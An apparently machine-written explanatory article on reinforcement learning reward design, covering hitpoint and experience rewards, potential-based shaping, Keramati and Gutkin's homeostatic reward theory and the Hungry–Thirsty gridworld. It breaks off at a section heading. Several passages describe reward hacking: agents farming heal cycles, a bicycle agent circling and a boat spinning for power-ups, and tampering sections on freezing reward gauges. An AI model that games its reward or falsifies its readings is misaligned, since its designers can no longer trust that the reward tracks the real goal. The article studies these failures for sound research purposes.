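# Training game agents on hitpoints, hunger and experience, and rewarding changes in them

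## Rewarding an agent for changes in its own condition

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a video game, and receives a number called the reward after each action. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In many games the agent also has a condition of its own, such as hitpoints, hunger or an experience level. A designer can show the agent these readings and can also reward it when they change. The idea has a precedent in Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's theory of animal motivation, which defines reward as the reduction of a bodily need.

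At each step, the agent receives an observation, which may be the pixels on the screen or a list of numbers. It chooses an action, and the game produces a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual form of this sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 counts as about 60 now if it arrives in 50 steps, and about 0.66 if it arrives in 500. The optimal policy is the one with the highest average return.

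Showing the agent its hitpoints helps because the right action depends on them. A character with 100 hitpoints can survive a fight that would kill it at 5. If the observation leaves the number out, the two situations can look the same, and a policy without memory then has to treat them the same. Even an agent that sees the screen may not see the number, since some games keep it in a menu. A policy with memory could add up the damage the character has taken, but it would first have to learn to do so.

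A second reason is that many algorithms train a critic alongside the policy to estimate how much reward is still to come, and this estimate is harder to learn if the reward depends on something the critic cannot see. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained an agent in small mazes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that trains a policy by small, limited updates. They added an extra reward that depended on the agent's position on the whole map, while the agent and its critic saw only a patch of squares around it. With a patch of 5 by 5 squares, 3 of 10 runs with the extra reward never learned the easier maze, while every run without it did. The researchers suggest the critic's difficulty as one explanation, but they did not test it.

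Designers reward changes in hitpoints, hunger and experience because the task's own reward is usually rare. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes rewards that appear only after long sequences of actions, so late that the agent cannot easily tell which action earned them. An untrained agent that is rewarded only for finishing a game may never receive a reward. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava maze, a line of lava with one opening crosses the grid, and the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal on the far side. By the end of training, agents trained on that reward alone seldom died but often ran out of time, and in 88% of those timeouts they had not crossed the lava.

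Shaping reward is reward added to the task's own reward to speed up learning. Bahrpeyma notes that the agent trains on the sum of the two, while researchers still judge it on the task reward alone. Hitpoints and experience points are convenient sources of shaping reward because the game already computes them and they change often.

### Vitals, progress variables and three reward designs

Internal variables, the readings of an agent's own condition, come in two types, and rewarding them has different effects. Vitals, such as hitpoints and food, rise and fall and have a best value. Progress variables, such as experience points in most games, accumulate and have no best value.

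The simplest way to reward an agent for a variable x is to use the change in x, x(new) − x(old), as the reward. Under this two-way reward, a gain adds to the agent's total and an equal loss subtracts the same amount. A gain-only reward equals the change when x rises and is zero otherwise. A homeostatic reward needs a setpoint, the value at which the vital needs no correction. The distance from the setpoint is the drive, and the reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next. With several vitals, the designer combines the distances into one number.

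Suppose a character starts with 100 hitpoints, loses 60 in a fight and then heals fully. With a setpoint of 100, and before any discounting, the rewards are these:

| Event | Two-way | Gain-only | Homeostatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 100 to 40 | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| Heals from 40 to 100 | +60 | +60 | +60 |
| Whole cycle | 0 | +60 | 0 |

The two-way and homeostatic rewards agree here only because the setpoint is also the maximum. If food runs from 0 to 100 with a setpoint of 70, a character that eats its way from 70 to 90 earns 20 under the two-way reward and loses 20 under the homeostatic one, because it is now 20 away from the setpoint. The choice between the two rewards therefore hardly matters for hitpoints, but it does matter for food or body temperature.

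The two-way total is zero because the hitpoints end at the value they started from. In general, if x takes the values x₀, x₁, x₂ up to x_T, the rewards are (x₁ − x₀), (x₂ − x₁) and so on. In this telescoping sum, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only x_T − x₀ remains. The total undiscounted two-way reward therefore depends only on the hitpoints at the start and end of the episode, however many fights and healings occur in between.

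### Repeating a cycle for reward

The gain-only reward does not cancel in this way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that over any closed cycle it equals half of the variable's total movement, counting both rises and falls. In the example, the total movement is 120, so the agent receives 60, and it can collect that reward again by getting hurt and healing again. Repeating a cycle that gives reward without advancing the task is called farming. Agents playing Pokémon Red have farmed healing.

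Discounting limits the return from farming, but often not enough to make finishing the game more rewarding. Suppose γ is 0.99 and each cycle takes 50 steps, with the injury on the first step and the healing on the last. Repeating the cycle forever is worth about 93 at the start, while a reward of 100 for finishing the game 500 steps later is worth less than 1.

In the best-known case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen quotes their account of the first attempts in his lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). The agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal and lost none for moving away again, so it kept circling its starting point, in loops 20 to 50 metres in radius. Klassen reduces the problem to a short track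 where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step forward makes the reward for that step 2, while a step back still gives −1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1, and without discounting, enough repetitions give more reward than reaching the goal. If each step back also subtracts 3, the round trip gives −2, the same as with no bonus.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a gain-only bonus that rewarded an agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent failed to learn the task in all 20 runs, on two mazes. The trained agents moved in loops in almost every episode, and the bonus in episodes that ran out of time totaled 11.0 to 11.5. Under a potential-based version of the same distance signal, which also penalizes moving away, the total was 2.05 to 2.50. The mazes measure only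 9 by 9 squares and the experiment used one configuration of PPO, so the result does not show that every gain-only reward fails. A healing bonus that is small compared with the task's rewards may do no harm.

In most games, experience points never fall, so an agent cannot collect reward by losing 60 points and regaining them, and the two-way and gain-only rewards are identical. The sum still telescopes, so the total reward equals the final points minus the initial points, but the final number has no upper limit. If a weak monster reappears every time the character leaves the room, and each kill gives 10 points, then 20 kills give 200 and 200 kills give 2,000, whether or not the character gets further in the game. The agent is farming a cycle of events in the game, while the variable itself only rises. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that did something close to this,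 spinning in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

### The potential-based shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy alone. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state of the game. For a move from state s to state s′, the added reward is

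F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With this form, the combined reward has the same optimal policies as the original task. The potential can be almost anything, including the character's hitpoints.

The reason is again a telescoping sum, this time with discounting. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that over an episode of N steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the shaped return equals the original return plus γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start). The start term shifts every policy's return equally because the agent's actions don't affect the starting state, but the end term depends on those actions and can change which policy is best. In Grześ's example, one exit from a state gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. For any γ above 10/99, the shaped agent prefers the exit with no reward. Grześ's remedy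 is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary as well as sufficient. As *Robusta* (2021) restates the result, for any shaping reward without this form, there is some environment and task reward for which no policy optimal under the combined reward is optimal for the task. This shows only that each such reward does damage in some game, which may not be the designer's. A designer who leaves the potential form therefore loses a guarantee that holds without knowing anything about the game.

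Most hitpoint rewards depart from the theorem's form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A reward for gains with an equal penalty for losses, for example, is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the theorem's reward into that plain difference and a further term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′), which applies at every step. The plain difference therefore equals the theorem's reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′) per step. With γ = 0.99 and hitpoints as the potential Φ, the agent receives an extra 1 per step at full health (100 hitpoints) and an extra 0.4 per step at 40.

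Rewarding the plain difference changes what the agent learns to prefer. Compare a character that waits for 50 steps at 100 hitpoints with one that loses 60 on the first step and regains them on the last. Under the theorem's form, both receive a discounted total of about −39.5, so only the task reward can lead the agent to prefer one over the other. Under the plain difference, the idle character receives 0 and the injured one about −23, so the agent is rewarded for staying healthy whether or not that helps with the task. This preference is useful in some games, but it works against the task in games where the agent has to take damage to make progress.

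Designers who reward the plain difference usually also depart from the theorem at the end of an episode. The theorem requires the potential to be zero there, so a character who wins with 80 hitpoints must have 80 deducted from its shaping total on the last step. Skipping this deduction adds a preference for finishing in good health. The omission matters more with experience points. The deduction would cancel all the reward the agent had received for gaining them, so a designer who skips it makes experience part of the goal.

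### What the theorem does not promise about learning

The guarantee concerns the best policy, not whether or how soon an agent will find it. In their lava maze, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared a potential based on the shortest walkable path with one based on straight-line distance, both in the theorem's exact form. They scored each run by the area under its success curve, where 1 means success throughout training. With the larger of the two views, the walkable-path potential averaged 0.84, the task reward alone 0.56 and the straight-line potential 0.45. The last two did not differ reliably. On a humanoid robot, a far larger problem, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that potential-based shaping brought only marginal gains in learning speed, though it made results less dependent on the size of each reward term.

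Even an ideal potential can fail, depending on the agent's initial estimates of future reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tested an agent on a 25-by-25 grid with the best potential available, the true value of every square. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

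They also point out an awkward property of positive potentials, which matters for any vital that recovers slowly. In the theorem's form, the shaping reward is negative when the potential rises by less than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. At 80 hitpoints and γ = 0.99, that threshold is about 0.8. A character that regenerates half a hitpoint per step therefore receives about −0.3 each step, although its health is improving. This penalty does not change the best policy, but an agent early in training learns largely from single steps.

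A homeostatic reward has a different problem if the designer puts it into the theorem's form. The potential is then minus the drive, so it is negative whenever the character is in need, and it must go to zero when the episode ends. A character at 40 hitpoints with a setpoint of 100 has a potential of −60. If it dies on the next step, the potential rises to zero and the shaping reward is +60. Healing by 10 hitpoints would have given only 10.5. The shaping rewards balance out over a whole episode, so dying does not become the best policy, but the reward on that single step favors dying over healing. Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw the same effect when the deficit was distance to the goal. During the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes ended in the lava with shaping based on straight-line distance, against 22.5% without shaping.

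Using hitpoints as the potential removes the reward for dying. This potential differs from minus the drive only by a constant 100, and such a shift leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the potential is still zero at the end. However, the step that wins the game now carries a penalty as well. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this kind of shift on the easier maze with the 5-by-5 view, in 10 new runs. Two of them never learned, compared with 3 of 10 with the unshifted potential. They did not determine the cause.

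### Tampering with the reading

Farming follows the game's ordinary rules, so the character really does get hurt and heal. Tampering means changing the reading used to compute the reward without doing what the reading was meant to track. Skalse and colleagues treat both as reward hacking, their term for when pursuing an imperfect stand-in for the true goal leads to poor results on the goal itself. Their examples of tampering include interfering with sensors and with the memory that stores the reward signal.

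They also call the line between tampering and other exploits somewhat imprecise, and hitpoints illustrate why. If an agent finds a bug that writes 100 into the game's hitpoint counter, the character does become harder to kill, because that counter is the character's health. But if the designer's software reads hunger from a gauge on the screen and the agent finds a way to freeze the gauge at full, the character keeps starving and the reading no longer tracks its hunger. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a forum post, makes the similar point that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because it applies only when a lie is detected.

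Penalizing losses stops an agent from getting hurt on purpose to be rewarded for healing, but it doesn't protect against false readings. If a gauge falsely jumps from 40 to 100, the agent gets a reward of 60 under the two-way, gain-only and homeostatic rewards alike, and no penalty follows as long as the gauge stays at 100. Researchers have tested whether an agent will learn to falsify its readings when it can, using a gridworld where the agent can reset its own needs.

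## Keramati and Gutkin's theory of reward as reduced bodily need

Homeostatic reward goes back to a theory that the psychologist Clark Hull published in 1943. In Hull's account, a bodily need such as a lack of food produces a drive, and an animal learns to repeat behavior that reduced the drive. This became the dominant theory of motivation in psychology during the 1940s and 1950s, but several findings counted against it. Animals eat and drink before they have any measurable shortage. Money and a light that predicts food both motivate behavior, although neither reduces a need. Animals also do not seem to find food injected into a vein rewarding, even though it reduces a need.

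Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), returned to Hull's idea to connect two later bodies of theory. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal could learn to collect as much reward as possible, but it takes the reward as given, so a food pellet is worth the same to a starving animal as to a full one. Theories of homeostasis, the process that keeps body temperature, blood sugar and similar variables within narrow limits, explain when an animal needs to eat, because a deviation from a setpoint triggers a correction, but they don't explain how the animal learns which path leads to food. Keramati and Gutkin proposed computing the reward from these deviations and passing it to an ordinary learning algorithm. This also explains why money and the light can be rewarding, because such algorithms transfer value from a reward to whatever predicts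 it.

Konidaris and Barto had already used a similar reward, based on a fall in drive, for a simulated robot in 2006. Keramati and Gutkin added a single measure of distance across all the needs, and a proof of what an agent with this reward ends up doing. Their 2014 paper, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, then applied the theory to experiments on animals.

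### The drive function

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the current levels of the animal's vitals, and h₁*, h₂* and so on their setpoints. The drive is

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

The reward is the fall in this drive. With n = m = 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the setpoint. With m = 1, it is a sum over the needs, so thirst has no effect on the value of food. For an animal with only one need, the drive is the deviation raised to the power n/m. If n is larger than m, each further unit of deviation adds more drive than the one before.

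Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1. Take n = 4 and m = 2, so that the drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers, and give food and water a setpoint of 10 each. A meal that adds 2 units of food then earns these rewards:

| Food | Water | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 36.2 | 16.5 | 19.7 |
| 7 | 8 | 9.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 4 | 37.1 | 36.0 | 1.1 |
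| 10 | 8 | 4.0 | 5.7 | −1.7 |

The meal is more than three times as rewarding for the animal with 4 units of food as for the one with 7. Severe thirst cuts the meal's reward from 5.7 to 1.1, and the reward is negative when food is already at its setpoint.

Experiments on animals show effects in the same direction. In one standard test, a rat must press a lever more times for each new portion of food, and researchers record when it gives up. Rats keep going longer when they are hungrier and when the portions are bigger. Hunger also inhibits sexual behavior, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of exponents that reproduces these results, so the results are not an independent test of the drive function.

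In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin printed the condition on the exponents as m > n > 2, but that order gives the wrong result. With n = 3, m = 6 and hunger as the only need, the meal would be worth 0.45 to an animal 6 units short of food and 0.73 to one only 3 units short.

### Why seeking reward keeps deviations small

Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂, D₃ for the drive after each step. The discounted return is

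R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign at the end of a step and once with a plus sign at the start of the next. The two terms in D₁ are −D₁ and γD₁, which add up to −(1 − γ)D₁. The two terms in D₂ add up to −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting all of them gives

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The last bracket is the discounted sum of the deviations. The animal cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so the behavior that collects the most reward also keeps this sum smallest. Because drive is never negative, the return can never exceed D₀. This limit matters for the gridworld agent that can reset its own needs.

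If γ is 0.9, an animal that starts with a drive of 10 earns 10 by going straight to the setpoint, 9 by waiting one step first, and −10 + 18 = 8 if its drive first rises to 20 and then falls to zero. Without discounting, all three paths earn 10, because the rewards add up to the overall drop in drive. The animal would then have no reason to avoid a dangerous detour, as long as it recovered in the end. A discount factor close to 1 gives it only a weak reason, since at γ = 0.99 the three paths earn 10, 9.9 and 9.8.

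The proof covers paths that end at the setpoint. If an episode of T steps stops with the drive at D_T, the same algebra gives a further penalty of γᵀD_T, equal to the penalty for staying at that drive forever. An agent that starves to death is therefore penalized as if its final hunger lasted forever, provided the designer computes the last reward from the final hunger reading.

The result also connects homeostatic reward to the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) mention this link in their review of the theory, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. If the potential is minus the drive, homeostatic reward is the undiscounted change in potential, so it equals the theorem's reward minus (1 − γ)D′, where D′ is the drive after the step. This small extra term is the only source of the agent's preference for staying near the setpoint.

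Keramati and Gutkin concluded that animals need to discount the future to keep their bodies stable, and offered this as an explanation of why they do so. One of the peer reviewers, whose reports the journal eLife published, replied that the problem arises only within the theory. The objection has force, because rewarding the animal with minus its current drive at every step would give the three paths totals of 0, −10 and −20, separating them without any discounting. The reviewer also thought that the growing uncertainty of the future explains discounting better. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation. After reading in another review that the equivalence follows from defining reward as reduced deviation, they added the words "within this framework" to the abstract.

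They also state that their results hold for any form of discounting. An animal that discounts differently will still prefer the direct path in this example, but the exact equivalence requires γ to be the same at every step. If the discount from one step to the next changes with the delay, the animal minimizes a sum of deviations that it weights differently from rewards.

### Anticipation and risk

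Hull's theory could not explain why an animal would move away from its setpoint on purpose. Rats, for example, shiver after a signal that they are about to be put in a cold place, and their temperature rises above normal. Keramati and Gutkin calculated when this is worthwhile. Suppose the cold will lower the temperature by 2 degrees, the drive is the square of the deviation, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An animal that does nothing has a drive of 0 after the signal and 4 in the cold, for a discounted sum of 3.96. An animal that first warms itself by 1 degree has a drive of 1 both times, which lowers the sum to 1.99. The best amount of early warming is close to half the expected drop.

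That result depends on large deviations producing disproportionately more drive than small ones. If drive were proportional to the deviation, it would be best not to shiver early at all, because each degree of warming would add as much drive now as it removed later, and the later reduction is discounted.

Keramati and Gutkin tested their theory against data from a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham. Each day, rats were given a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day their temperature fell well below normal, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. After four days without ethanol, this response had weakened, and the next injection once again caused a larger drop in temperature.

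The simulated agent sees the cue and chooses between doing nothing and starting a response that raises its temperature. The ethanol follows an hour later. The reward for each choice is the discounted fall in drive over the next 24 hours, and the agent gradually learns to start the response. The average temperatures of 500 simulated agents follow the same course as those in the experiment, including the rise on the day without ethanol.

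Keramati and Gutkin told the reviewers that they had fitted the model's parameters to the eight training days and kept the same values for the later days. Only the later days therefore test the model, and they are a modest test, on results that had been public for over thirty years. The rise on the ninth day also follows almost directly from the setup, since any agent that has learned to warm itself at the cue will overheat when the ethanol does not come. The model explains why an animal would learn to raise its temperature in response to the cue, but the ability to do so was built into the simulation.

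In the theory, the same curvature produces risk aversion. In the second row of the table above, with food at 7 and water at 8, the first unit of food gives a reward of 4.2 and the next only 1.5. An even chance of two units or nothing therefore gives an average reward of 2.9, less than the 4.2 from one unit for certain. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments with the same average amount of food, one steady and one variable. The agent learned to prefer the steady one. They did not fit this simulation to a particular experiment, so it shows only that the model agrees with the general finding that animals and people avoid risk.

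### Estimating the effect of food before digestion

Food can take hours to change the state of the body, so a reward defined by that change would come too late for learning to work well. The definition also doesn't explain why dopamine neurons, which are thought to carry the brain's learning signal, respond to unexpected food at once, or why animals like the taste of saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Keramati and Gutkin addressed these problems by assuming that the brain estimates from taste, smell and other sensations how much the food will change the body's levels, and computes the reward from that estimate. The levels themselves change only by the true amount.

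The theory predicts that water should reward a thirsty animal only if the animal senses it. McFarland tested this in 1969 with thirsty birds that had learned to peck a green key for water. He switched off the green key and gave them a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and the birds soon pecked it often, then slowed down as their thirst passed. For the other group, the key delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and the birds never began pecking it often.

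In the simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, the estimate equals the true amount for water in the mouth and zero for water in the stomach. The agents behaved like the birds. Their pecking rose because they learned that the key gives water, then fell because they approached the setpoint. A standard reinforcement learning model with a fixed reward explains only the rise, and a pure regulation model explains only the fall. For the group with the tube, however, the zero estimate guaranteed the result, because an agent that estimates no benefit from the water gets no reward to learn from.

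McFarland also found that birds stop drinking after the same total amount of water, whatever share of it goes straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin chose their parameters to match the first experiment, then reproduced this one without changing them. An agent that gets half its water through the tube learns to expect only half a unit per peck, so it pecks more slowly, but it stops at the same setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real animals will also reach the setpoint sooner when they drink a larger share of the water by mouth.

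Later evidence goes against the strictest version of the assumption. Yoshida and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Grove and colleagues separated the effects of fluid in the mouth from its effects after absorption. The mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. An estimate based on taste can explain this only if the animal later corrects it using the fluid's effect on the body. Keramati and Gutkin allow for such correction, but the simulation of McFarland's birds does not include it for water they cannot taste.

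Using an estimate also removes the protection against farming. If the animal with food at 7 and water at 8 expects 2 units of food from saccharin and gets none, it gets a reward of 5.7 though its levels don't change. It can repeat this, so the rewards no longer telescope. Keramati and Gutkin therefore limit their equivalence proof to estimates that are correct on average. Saccharin is like a false gauge reading in a game, and the false reward stops only when the animal learns that the taste is misleading.

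Overeating is harder for the theory to explain. The journal's editors at first objected that obesity and drug use contradict the idea that behavior keeps the body stable. Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for very palatable food, because of evidence that such food triggers dopamine release even in animals that are not hungry. Simulated agents that started 50 units below the setpoint ate ordinary food until they reached it. With palatable food, which carried the bonus, they ate more in total and settled above the setpoint. Given a choice, they preferred the palatable food.

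If the drive is the square of the deviation, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the nutrition in each portion. With T = 8 and K = 2, the agent behaves as if its setpoint were 2 units higher. The bonus describes overeating more than it explains it, since Keramati and Gutkin added it to produce the behavior and did not fit its size to data. The bonus also breaks the equivalence. An agent that eats, burns off the food and eats again earns T each time, so its total reward has no upper limit.

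### Setpoints and lethal states

One reviewer called the setpoint and the distance from it a "convenient fiction". Many researchers prefer to describe body weight, for instance, as a settling point, the level at which opposing processes such as eating and energy use balance without any part of the body having to represent it as a target. Keramati and Gutkin replied that one can describe any such system with an energy function that is lowest at the settling point, and that this function plays the role of the drive. They also pointed to temperature-sensitive neurons in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates the body's internal state. These neurons help hold body temperature near 37°C.

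The reply shows that a system without an explicit target can still have something like a drive, but not that the drive is symmetrical, as in Keramati and Gutkin's equation, where being 2 units too high is exactly as bad as being 2 units too low. They suggest that evolution set the setpoints and exponents, and that a future extension in which setpoints shift with experience might explain addiction. Yoshida and colleagues report that a later version with a moving setpoint has been used to model cocaine addiction.

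The same reviewer noticed that the theory allows an animal to reach any bodily state and come back. But an animal whose temperature reaches 45°C dies, so it cannot learn from experience that this state is bad. Keramati and Gutkin responded with a simulation in which an agent starts with no knowledge, 30 units from its setpoint, and moves its level up or down one unit at a time. At first it moves at random, so it is unlikely to keep going in one direction. The chance of ten increases in a row is about one in a thousand. The agent receives a penalty whenever it moves away from the setpoint, which makes it less likely to go that way again. Over a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint.

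The result depends on the small steps. Among 100,000 simulated agents that each took 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61, so a lethal limit at 60 would have killed at least one of them. An animal that can fall off a cliff, or a game character that can lose all its hitpoints in one attack, may get no mild warnings first. The researchers also report that agents stayed within bounds without any discounting, a case in which the equivalence proof does not show that the direct path is better. This suggests that these agents stay safe at least partly because they learn step by step, and not only because of the preference for small deviations that the proof establishes.

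A reviewer also doubted that anyone could prove the theory wrong, and Keramati and Gutkin added a list of predictions. One is that the reward from a portion of food rises with its size until the portion fills the animal's need, then declines, and that a large enough portion becomes a penalty. In several earlier models, reward is the animal's hunger multiplied by the amount of food, so a bigger portion is always better. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that an animal offered two outcomes that cancel each other out will first take the one that reduces its drive.

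Keramati and Gutkin's third prediction is that an animal used to pressing a lever for 1 gram of food will press in a short burst when the portion suddenly drops to 0.125 grams, then settle into a faster steady rate than before. The animal first waits as long as it usually does after a full portion, finds the new portion too small, and has to press several times to catch up. If the animal simply acted whenever it dropped below its setpoint, it should switch directly to the faster rate.

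### Extending the theory to continuous time

Keramati and Gutkin's equations move in discrete steps, and the body changes only when an outcome arrives. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, object that such an agent could reach its setpoint once and then do nothing forever. They add that its discount factor counts actions instead of time, so it discounts a one-second delay and a one-hour delay equally if each takes one step. The first objection applies to the general equations more than to the risk experiment, where the agent did use up energy as it went along.

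In their version, the body's levels drift constantly, and the reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling. Integration by parts then takes the place of the step-by-step sum. If V is the discounted future reward from a given moment, d the drive at that moment and J the discounted total of future drive, then

V = d + ln(γ) · J.

Because γ is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the policy with the highest V again has the lowest J. For γ = 0.99 the logarithm is −0.01005, almost the same as the −0.01 in the version with discrete time steps. The proof requires the levels to stay within bounds, which is a reasonable assumption for a body.

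Laurencon and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent in a closed two-dimensional area with four resources at fixed places. The agent could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. Moving caused one kind of fatigue and going without sleep caused another, and too much of either limited what the agent could do. The agent had access from the start to how far each level was from its setpoint, but it had to learn how its actions affected its body. One neural network learned to predict those effects, and a second learned to estimate J, the total of future drive.

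After training, the researchers mapped the second network's estimates of future drive over the whole area. When the agent lacked a resource, the estimates were lowest near that resource, so the agent had learned where to go for each need. The maps show the network's predictions, which are weaker evidence than a record of the agent's levels over a long life, and the researchers present the algorithm as a proof of concept. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues followed up in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024). They used a simpler area with two resources, with setpoints of 1 and 2, and report that the agent again learned to regulate its levels. Other researchers have since trained larger agents with several needs.

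### Sodium appetite and dopamine

If the theory is right, the brain's learning signal should depend on the state of the body. Many neuroscientists take short bursts of dopamine activity to signal how much better an outcome is than the animal expected. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the hunger hormone ghrelin increases dopamine activity, while leptin and insulin, which signal stored fat and available carbohydrate, reduce it. One reviewer answered that the dopamine system can receive signals about the body without serving to keep the body stable. The reviewer also noted that the background level of dopamine stays high throughout a meal, although each bite should be worth less than the one before. Keramati and Gutkin replied that their model covers only the short bursts.

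Salt allows a sharper test, because the same taste should be rewarding to an animal that lacks sodium and unpleasant to one that has too much. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Duriez and colleagues used the theory to explain dopamine responses to sodium that vary with both the taste and the animal's need. Hsu and colleagues found in 2020 that thirst affects dopamine bursts through a brain region that monitors the body's fluids. Uchida and colleagues modeled sodium appetite with homeostatic reward in 2022, and Ozawa and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint that dopamine signals for water and salt change with the body's balance of both. The review treats this work as support for the theory's claim that one need can lower the value of what satisfies another.

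These studies support the broad idea that bodily need changes the value of an outcome. They are weaker evidence for the exact drive function, because a model that multiplies reward by need would also make salt more valuable to an animal that lacks it. Gutkin coauthored the review and the study by Duriez and colleagues, but Ozawa's and Uchida's studies are by other researchers.

Keramati and Gutkin limit the theory to rewards that correspond to something the body regulates, which leaves out social rewards and the appeal of novelty. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal to extend it to money, with people's financial goals as setpoints. In a game, experience points would fit the theory only if the designer picked a target for them. An agent would then lose reward for every point it gained beyond the target.

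## Choosing a reward from hunger and thirst in a small gridworld

Keramati and Gutkin's theory defines reward as a fall in drive. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead tried thousands of rewards on simulated agents to find the one that led to the best behavior. One of their two test environments, the Hungry–Thirsty domain, has since been used to test how well people design rewards.

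The domain is a 6-by-6 grid, with walls that divide it into four rooms and gaps that connect them. Food is in one corner and water in another. These corners vary between agents but stay the same throughout an agent's life. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and relieves hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water and relieves thirst, which then has a 1 in 10 chance of returning at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat.

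The designer's measure of success, which Singh and colleagues call fitness, is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Thirst lowers fitness only indirectly, because an agent that never drinks cannot keep eating. The best behavior is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns and walk back to the water.

### The search over reward tables

The agent observes its location and whether it is hungry and thirsty. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on hunger and thirst, so each reward function is a table of four numbers, one for each combination of the two. At every step, the agent receives the number for its current condition, whether or not that condition has just changed.

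They tested 3,240 tables with values between −1 and 1. Under each table, agents learned for 75,000 steps with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of every action in every situation and corrects the estimate after each step. The researchers averaged fitness over many layouts and scored each table at its best combination of learning rate and random exploration. The winner was this table:

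| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The most obvious reward, a positive number when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Reward tables with one value for hungry and another for not hungry did better, but many tables that also depended on thirst beat the best of them. All of these gave a hungry agent less reward if it was also thirsty. Fitness peaked when this thirst penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value helped. Some other tables kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but rewarded this so much that the agents ate too rarely.

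The thirst penalty helps because drinking has no immediate effect on fitness. An agent rewarded only for eating must reach the food before it gets thirsty again, then learn over many trips that the drink made the meal possible. With the penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) describes the same obstacle for algorithms that design rewards automatically. Most of them build on actions that earn the task's own reward, such as eating, and have difficulty with drinking.

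The small penalty for hunger probably also helps by making the agent explore more. The agent's estimates start near zero, so under a negative reward any action it tries soon looks worse than the actions it has not tried. A reward table whose lowest value is zero doesn't have this effect, which Singh and colleagues suggest is why the most obvious reward failed. Müller and Kudenko's grid experiment also depended on the agent's initial estimates.

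Neither penalty gives the agent a reason to stay at the water. A hungry agent loses 0.01 per step there, while each meal earns at least 0.5, so drinking is worthwhile only because it prepares the agent to eat. The agent cannot exploit the odd-looking extra reward for being fed and thirsty by eating while thirsty.

### A reward chosen for the behavior it produces

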